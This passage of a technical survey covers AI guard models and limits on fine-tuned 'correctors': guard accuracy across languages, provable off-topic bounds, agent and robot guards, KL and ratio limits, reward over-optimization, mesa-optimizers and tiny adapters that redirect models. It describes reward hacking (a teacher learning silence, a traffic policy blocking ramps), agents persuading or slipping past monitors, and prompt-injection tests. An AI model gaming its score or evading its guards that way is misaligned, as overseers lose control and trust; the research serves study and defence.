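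Many guards also work much less well outside English. The Qwen Team tested several on harmful prompts in dozens of languages. WildGuard's F1 score fell from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic, and averaged 37.5 over 30 less-tested languages. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode fell only from 92.1 to 83.9 on the same comparison. Its training data covered many languages, partly through machine translation, so this weakness seems fixable.

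*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers. The guards differed widely in their balance of false alarms and misses, which a single accuracy figure does not show. Some older guards, including the ShieldGemma series, blocked far too much, and even strong guards did badly on text they could not decode.

Tests of whole systems can also credit a guard with refusals that came from the base model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separates the two, which is easy because a guard's block replaces the model's answer. With the same base model, the system refused 100 of 100 harmful requests when the guard read images and text, and 91 when the guard read only text. The first guard blocked 99 of the requests, but the second blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the base model's own training. If someone attached the second guard to a less cautious model, the apparent protection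 would disappear.

### A provable bound on off-topic answers

All of this evidence comes from tests, and a new kind of prompt could overturn it. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a guaranteed limit, for every possible prompt, on how likely a system built for one subject is to give a particular off-topic answer.

Their method, VALID, uses a small *guide model* trained only on text about the permitted subject. Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $G(y)$ be the probability that the guide model writes $y$ without seeing the prompt. The software draws an answer of $N$ tokens from the base model and accepts it only if

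$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where $k$ sets the strictness. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. On each try, the base model draws $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and the software accepts it only if that probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Over $T$ tries, the probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the whole system returns $y$ therefore satisfies

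$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,T\,G(y).$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so rewording it can't raise the limit, but doubling the number of tries doubles the limit.

For example, with a 20-token answer, $k = 5$ and one try, the limit is $(32 \times 0.001)^{20}$, or about $10^{-30}$, if the answer is off topic and the guide model gives each token a probability of 0.001. If the answer is on topic and each token has a probability of 0.05, the limit is $(32 \times 0.05)^{20}$, which is more than 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer.

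Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with a base model of 8 billion parameters and a guide model of 184 million. The threshold that best separated off-topic answers from medical ones rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the medical ones. To guarantee that every off-topic answer in their test set had a probability below $10^{-5}$, they had to reject 15% of good medical answers. The score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with that limit and to 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$.

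A service that answers ten requests a second handles about 315 million a year. A limit of $10^{-5}$ would still allow one particular off-topic answer about 3,150 times a year. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for such a service, and their results imply that this limit would reduce accuracy considerably.

The bound also applies to each answer separately. There are too many ways to word an off-topic answer to add up the bounds for all of them, so the total probability of going off topic has no useful proven bound. Emde and colleagues instead check a finite sample of such answers.

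More importantly, an on-topic answer can still be unsafe. The guide model often cannot tell a sentence from its opposite, so a wrong dose may pass as easily as the right one. Because it ignores the prompt, it can also accept a sensible answer to the wrong question. In one example, it would accept "Once a year" from a tax adviser asked how often someone should shower. The method suits a company that wants to keep its medical chatbot on topic, but it provides little protection against bad medical advice.

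### Guards for agents and robots

When a system acts instead of only writing, the guard has often been a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human guards with a guard model in a coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what the study was measuring, rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the guard model blocked 89% of the same commands. People also grew less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

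The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, but the gap is large enough that a habit of clicking "approve" looks like a poor safeguard. In a separate test of instructions hidden in web pages and files, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the guard on. Without it, the average success rate against the company's latest models was 0.09%, so the models' own training probably accounts for most of this resistance.

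Researchers disagree about whether a separate guard should handle a robot's safety. Some favour building safety into the base model, because training can make it part of how the model represents situations and chooses actions, so that it avoids dangerous plans. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, but object that it leaves nothing to stop the motors when the model meets a hazard its training didn't cover, and catastrophic failures are rare in training data. They want every command to pass through a guard that engineers can test and update separately.

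The argument for a guard depends on the guard making different mistakes from the model. If the model proposes a dangerous action 1% of the time and the guard misses 5% of dangerous actions at random, dangerous actions get through 0.05% of the time. If both learned from similar data and the guard misses 60% of the model's dangerous actions, the rate is 0.6%, 12 times as high. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that guards built on large pretrained models may share the model's blind spots. This weakens the case for such guards more than the case for a simple limit on force or speed.

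Stopping also does not always make a robot safe. In an example from the same paper, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A guard with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would have the guard raise the minimum distance from the child from the usual 30 centimetres to one metre. The robot would then slow down, go around and put the pan somewhere farther away.

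Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guard to find such alternatives. Let $\ell(s)$ measure how far state $s$ is from failure, such as the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. The value of the current situation $z$ is

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on. The guard estimates the same quantity for each action the agent proposes. If the result is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guard substitutes the action with the highest value. If driving straight on would eventually bring the margin to −1 metre and turning left would keep it at 2 metres, the guard turns left, even if the collision is still several seconds away.

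They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to do this from text descriptions of a simulated road. When it steered the car itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of trials, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a controller with exact knowledge of the car's position. When it guarded three other language models that were driving, it raised their success rates more than a guard that could only flag danger and stop. The flag-and-stop guard had fewer collisions, but only because the simulation ended when it raised an alarm, whereas a real car at speed can't stop instantly.

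The method also worked on a shopping task, where an agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. The trained guard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the untrained model of the same size succeeded from five. Eight carts are too few to say much about how reliable the guard is.

A guard that steers has far more authority than one that only blocks, and it can cause a crash as well as prevent one. In the driving test, the steering guard failed to recognise 44% of the actions after which its own recovery manoeuvres could not save the car. Training it also requires a simulator that shows the real consequences of actions, which exists for a car on a simple road but not for most office or household work. Where stopping is harmless, as with most text, a guard that only blocks seems preferable.

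### When the base model understands more than its guard

Guards are usually smaller than the models they monitor, because running a second model of the same size on every request would roughly double the computation. A small guard can be enough when recognising a problem is easier than producing the answer. For example, VALID's guide model answers medical questions poorly but can still recognise text that is not about medicine.

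In the driving results, a guard with 1 billion parameters improved an agent with 8 billion, but this adds little evidence that a guard can improve a more capable agent. The larger agent drove badly and the guard was trained specifically for driving, so the guard was the more capable of the two at this task. A harder test would use an agent that drives better than its guard and understands risks that the guard does not.

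A guard that is less capable than the base model can make two kinds of error. It may let harmful text through because it cannot follow a code, a language or chemistry that the base model handles easily. It may also block a sound action because it doesn't understand why the action is safe. Blocking everything the guard cannot interpret would prevent the first kind of error, but it would also refuse people who write in less common languages and make the base model least useful on the hardest problems.

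An agent that understands more than its guard may also be able to persuade it to allow actions it should block. Claude Code's guard therefore reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and the results of commands made the guard worse at catching unauthorised actions. But the restriction means that if the agent tries to delete a job the user never named, the guard cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined occurred instead because the guard recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

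Reading the base model's activations is a more direct way to narrow the gap. If the base model has decoded a disguised request, a probe may be able to detect the meaning in its activations, even though the probe could never have decoded the text itself. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, with almost no extra computation. The probe and the classifier also made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

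This gives up some of the independence that Kim and colleagues ask for. The probe depends on how one model represents harm, so it needs new testing whenever that model changes, and it can detect only what the model represents. Adding a classifier that reads the text covers some of these failures, but neither will reliably catch a danger that the base model has missed and the classifier cannot interpret. Handing the case to a person helps only if that person understands it better and looks carefully. Most of Anthropic's testers did not look carefully, even when the command was plainly dangerous.

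## Optimizing an imperfect score inside a limit

A corrector can do harm without exceeding its limit. Training pushes it towards whatever raises its proxy score, and the limit rules out only some ways of doing so. A corrector that learns slowly may never find the worst behaviour its limit permits, but one trained hard enough may well find it if the score rewards that behaviour. How bad the behaviour can be depends on how the limit measures change. Of two limits that permit the same useful selection, one can let a rare harmful answer become 10,000 times as common as the other does.

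### A KL budget for a whole response

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to a prompt, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the combined system does. A *KL budget* of $K$ nats requires

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \le K.$$

Divergence adds up over tokens. Raising one token's probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.02 nats, and an average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

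Suppose the base model gives dangerous instructions with probability $p$. The cheapest way to raise this to $P$ is to scale up all the dangerous responses by one factor and scale down all the others by another, which costs

$$P\ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p}.$$

For $p$ = 0.000001 and $P$ = 0.76, the cost is about 10 nats.

| KL budget for the response | Highest probability a one-in-a-million event can reach |
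|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 41% |
| 10 nats | 76% |

Designers often use a penalty instead of a fixed budget, and train the system to maximize the average score $r$ minus β times the KL divergence from the frozen model $\pi_0$. The best policy then has the form $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If one response scores 20β higher than another, this policy multiplies the frozen model's odds of producing the first rather than the second by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A KL limit restricts how much probabilities increase on average, but it sets no maximum for any single response.

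### Limits on the probability ratio

A ratio limit does set one. If $\pi(y) \le c\,\pi_0(y)$ for every response, no event can become more than $c$ times as likely. Best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score, meets this limit with $c = n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability of each response when no two have the same score:

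$$\pi(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that a draw from the base model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. With 16 draws, a response with a base probability of 0.001 rises to 1.6% if it has the top score, and falls to about one in two million if its score is average. The full factor of $n$ therefore goes only to responses near the top of the ranking. A harmful response can be one of them if the scorer overrates it.

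The divergence of best-of-n is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.84 nats for $n = 16$. Beirami and colleagues proved this upper bound, which researchers had long treated as the exact value. If the base model has two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

A corrector limited to a KL divergence of 1.84 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 17%. Best-of-16 sampling also has a divergence of at most 1.84 nats, but it can raise that probability only to 16 in a million.

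A *quantilizer* also obeys a ratio limit. In the definition from *when to use quantilization*, it ranks the base distribution's options by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

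Each option's probability rises by a factor of at most $1/q$, so for any harm $h(y) \ge 0$,

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,h(y).$$

With $q$ = 0.01, a one-in-a-million harm becomes at most a one-in-10,000 harm. A quantilizer also gets the highest average score that any method, including more training, can reach under the same ratio limit, because it raises the probabilities of the best-scoring options by the full allowed factor until the total reaches 1.

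The guarantee depends on the base model rarely doing harm *on the given prompt*. If an attack gets the base model to answer harmfully 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 could answer harmfully every time. *When to use quantilization* defends a similar assumption for systems that learn from a human teacher: the teacher may leave some failures out of the reward, but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. This assumption seems reasonable for a careful teacher but less so for a language model under attack.

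If a system quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the factors multiply, as they do with limits on single tokens. The original limit holds only if the system quantilizes the plan as a whole.

### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of over-optimization. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao et al. replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that scores responses. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of those labels. Gao et al. then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

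The gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with α and β fitted to each proxy and method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, so four times the divergence of the peak wipes out the whole gain. For reinforcement learning it takes about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then confirmed it at $n$ = 60,000, about 10 nats.

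A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although this result might depend on the experiment's settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so a safe divergence limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

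A simple example shows why there is a peak. Suppose a proxy ranks responses correctly except that the top 1% are worthless. Let a response's true quality equal its rank, from 0 to 0.99, and be zero above that. The average quality of best-of-n is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1},$$

which is 0.49 for one draw, 0.81 for ten, 0.36 for 100 and less than 0.01 for 500.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as $n$ grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or has a single peak or trough. The proof assumes that the true reward is bounded and non-negative and depends only on the response's rank under the proxy. If there is a single peak, the best $n$ is straightforward to find, but the designer needs some true scores to calibrate it.

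A softer selection rule picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, this rule with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50.

Recent models still show the decline. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer reasoning problems and let a reward model choose among up to 512 answers. They compared this with choosing after a "caution" penalty for unusual answers. To compute the penalty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, then subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

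| Task | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The network was trained only on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so the reward model's scores were probably unreliable on those tasks.

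Yu and colleagues object to limits that keep the whole distribution of answers close to the base model's, because these penalize every unusual answer equally, including the good ones. The argument for such limits is that plain best-of-n can, in the worst case, fall further short as it draws more answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs problems where the shortfall grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of the number of draws.

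How much optimization a proxy can support also depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons and a share $p$ of all responses suits a given prompt, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

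$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.01, the bound stops rising at a KL budget of 8.7 nats. Ten times as much data raises that point by only 2.3 nats, so a designer who wants to loosen the budget by a few nats needs many times as many comparisons.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters was used instead of people to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain from best-of-n grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as predicted, though a curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well. Human preferences may be harder to learn than another model's.

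*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a case where optimizing an imperfect score leads to catastrophe. The agent knows its environment and maximizes a score that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes competence. A capable enough agent causes one unless the score carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. This is a good argument for limiting correctors, but a designer still has to find the right limit.

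### Rare errors of enormous size

A KL budget guarantees very little if the proxy score is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The paper proves that if the base model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target average score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

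For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for $t$ of at least 1, so its average is 2. A corrector could raise the probability of an error above one million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$. The average error would then rise to about 22, with a KL divergence from the frozen model of only 0.00015 nats. The higher training score would look like huge progress, although the other 99,999 responses in every 100,000 would be no better than before.

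When scores are light-tailed, a small divergence permits only a small rise in the average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are also independent, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

In tests, the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text that one of the models would greatly overrate. Producing the best text from this search in 1% of outputs would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This exploit was therefore not a practical problem for that model, and capping the score would rule it out. A score based on something like financial profit may be more vulnerable to it.

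With a ratio limit of 100, the probability of the extreme error in the example would have risen only from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-10}$. But the limit would not ensure that the corrector does any good. Kwa and colleagues study what happens when a system picks at random among responses above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises. Shrinking $q$, which raises the threshold, then loosens the limit on harm and eventually brings no benefit.

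### Staying close to an imitation of people

All these limits measure distance from the base model, which only imitates the people whose text or actions it learned from. If the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to something people never do, a corrector can raise that probability. The corrected model's KL divergence from the base model may be small even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

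Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this problem persists even for an ideal imitator, one that considers every computable policy and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In a situation that has never occurred before, the imitator cannot rule out the policy "act like a person until now, then maximize the score". If that switch adds $k$ bits to the program, the imitator gives this policy at least $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the policy that keeps acting like a person. A corrector can therefore get a nearly maximal score with a KL divergence that depends on $k$ but not on the length of the episode. More human data helps only by making simple new situations rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

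No real model is an ideal imitator, so the team also ran an experiment. Mixtral, a language model, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the teacher's side, rewarding positive sentiment in the student's replies. They enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token episode.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of its budget on the first few turns, after which the base model continued the silence while using almost no more of the budget. GPT-3.5 preferred the uncorrected teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

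Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average divergence per token, but silence was just as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider total divergence, since the average per token can be low even when one early, high-divergence change determines everything after it.

They also propose a more cautious base model, which considers several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. If three models give an action 1%, 0.1% and zero, the cautious model gives it zero, and no finite KL budget can permit that action. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true model of the people is among those considered, a KL budget relative to the cautious model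 is at least as strict as the same budget relative to the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model at a practical scale.

### Proxies that work only on ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true aim under familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

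They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Their limit uses the χ² divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the new policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later steps counting for less, and $\mu_0$ is the same for the base policy. If the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, then

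$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with each gain in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Suppose $r$ = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. With a χ² divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

The experiments compared penalties on this divergence with the usual KL penalty on individual actions. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

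| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For the chatbot, which gives one response per prompt, limiting actions and limiting visits are equivalent. The difference is largest where actions have lasting effects. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on action distributions alone can guarantee a gain in true reward.

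These results are somewhat optimistic because the table shows each kind of penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who has only the proxy could not choose the strength that way. The software also estimates the χ² divergence with another trained network, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't carry over exactly.

### Which limit blocks which exploit

One way to compare the limits is to make each one just loose enough to permit best-of-16, assuming no single response is likely. The table includes total variation distance, the largest difference between the two systems' probabilities for any single event.

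| Limit | Highest probability a one-in-a-million event can reach |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.78 | 78% |
| KL divergence of 1.84 nats | 17% |
| χ² divergence of 7.26 | 0.27% |
| Probability ratio of 16 | 0.0016% |

A total variation limit is the weakest because it doesn't depend on how unlikely an event was under the base model. It even allows responses that the base model would never give. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely, even if the base model is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

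A ratio limit gives by far the best protection against an exploit that is very rare under the base model, such as detailed instructions for a weapon. It holds whatever goal the corrector is optimizing, including one its designers didn't give it. Best-of-$n$ satisfies this limit automatically but requires $n$ draws. For a trained corrector, software can enforce the limit with a rejection test like VALID's, which compares each finished response's probability under the corrected system with its probability under the base model.

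Ratio limits do little about faults that are already common. If the base model flatters the user in 10% of its responses and the scorer rates flattering responses higher than others, best-of-16 returns a flattering response 81% of the time. The remedy is a better score or fewer draws. A penalty for unusual responses helps with strange responses that score well only because the reward model never learned to score them correctly, but it wouldn't help here because flattery is common.

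When harm builds up over many steps, as with the insulin doses, the limit has to cover either the states the system reaches or the whole sequence of actions.

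## Whether a small corrector can acquire a goal of its own

Training always optimizes a corrector for some score, but the corrector doesn't necessarily do any optimizing itself. Whether it does depends more on what its training rewards than on how small it is. A network with about a million weights can plan dozens of moves ahead. A corrector made of 13 trained numbers can't plan anything, though it can still redirect a much larger model.

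### Exploiting a score and pursuing a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents. A trained network that does this is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. The definition concerns what the network computes, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

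A corrector can exploit its score without pursuing a goal of its own, like the bottle cap. For example, the simulated teacher that learned to say nothing because silence scored well did not need to represent the score or weigh silence against other options. Training had already favored silence over the alternatives, so the teacher's silence could be a simple learned response.

The difference between a corrector that optimizes for a goal and one that has only learned habits matters most when conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it learns to reach red things instead, it earns the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it will then navigate competently to the wrong place. A corrector with only habits may also fail in a new setting, but by repeating its old corrections, whereas an optimizer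 can work out new corrections that serve the wrong goal.

Telling an optimizer from a system that isn't one is hard in practice. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that researchers can see only a little of what a neural network computes.

### Thirteen numbers that redirect a model

A small corrector with too few weights to do anything complicated may still be harmful if the base model can do the complicated computation.

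Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the low-rank adapter until almost nothing was left. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ of a frozen language model to

$$W + U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^\top.$$

The fixed matrices $U$, Σ and $V$ describe the few directions in which $W$ acts most strongly, and the $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training sets only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices share. With 13 such numbers, stored in 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

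The size of this improvement is uncertain. A table in the same paper gives the untrained 7-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 88.2% on GSM8K and the 3-billion-parameter version 76.0%. Measured from 88.2%, training the 13 numbers adds less than four percentage points. The table's untrained figures come from an earlier study, so a difference in test procedure may explain the discrepancy. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Across the table's six sets of problems, average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, compared with 55.2% when training could change all 7.6 billion weights. The same doubt about the baseline applies to these figures, but a difference in test procedure is less likely to account for a gain of about ten points.

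Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters than supervised training because it has less to store. Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce all the many details of wording in a worked solution, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to encode a method of solving mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its solutions longer. Larger models also needed smaller updates to get within 5% of the performance from full training. If this is right, the base model does the reasoning and the corrector only directs it, so a corrector that can't plan could still turn a base model's planning towards a bad end. This would become easier as base models grow. The evidence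 so far covers only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in their original training.

A follow-up from October by Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used no gradients. The software tries one setting of the adapter's numbers, measures the share of a batch of problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next setting. The team compared this search with reinforcement learning in 2,098 training runs on ten models. With one to four trained numbers, the search matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning while using about 30% of the training compute. It did better on the 7-billion-parameter base and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 and roughly as well on the other models.

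This makes redirection easier, since anyone who can load an adapter and score the answers can do it. It could also help a careful designer, who could test the combined system across the whole permitted range of a corrector with two numbers, which is impossible for one with a million weights.

A robot study from November shows how much damage a tiny update can do. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) froze a 7-billion-parameter model and trained between 8 and 384 parameters to make a simulated arm carry objects higher. Training rewarded height on two tasks and penalized success rates below 90%. They compared reinforcement learning with evolutionary search, which tries random variations and moves towards the best ones. They then tested the robot on eight other tasks, at which the frozen model alone succeeded 96% of the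 time. The heights in the table are approximate averages over the two training tasks.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning: extra height | Reinforcement learning: success on other tasks | Evolutionary search: extra height | Evolutionary search: success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 mm | 64% | 5 mm | 91% |
| 64 | 37 mm | 51% | 76 mm | 11% |
| 256 | 65 mm | 54% | 127 mm | 24% |
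| 384 | 70 mm | 37% | 117 mm | 28% |

With 256 numbers found by evolutionary search, the robot still succeeded in 92% of attempts at the two training tasks, so a designer who tested only those tasks would have missed the damage. Eight numbers found by reinforcement learning reduced the robot's success on the other tasks by a third while raising the arm by only 4 mm.

Scaling down the trained numbers repaired much of this. At 60% strength, the 256-number update from reinforcement learning still raised the arm by 32 mm, and success on the other tasks returned to 93%. Limiting the number of parameters did not help in the same way, since adapters with more parameters generally raised the arm further at equal success on the other tasks. Each setting had only one training run, so the individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern.

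### A plan inside a small network

An adapter like these is too small to hold a plan of its own, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a network with 1.29 million weights can hold one. The language model that Aligner uses as its corrector is more than 5,000 times larger than that network.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The network learned by reinforcement alone, without being programmed to plan. It received rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step.

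Taufeeque and colleagues say that a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read future actions from the network's activations, and changing those activations changes the actions to match. They trained a linear probe to read the direction in which each box would move, and it predicted about 90% of the moves 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations so that the probe read a different direction, the network's next action followed the edit in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any one of the alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level.

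The network also learned to delay. Early in some levels the player walks in a circle without touching a box, which reduces the reward, and the plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers ran the network on the opening position for six extra steps before letting it move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

A network can have a plan without searching for it. The team defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They found no signal that recorded the value of each plan, and no correlation between how much thinking time the network needed for a level and how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

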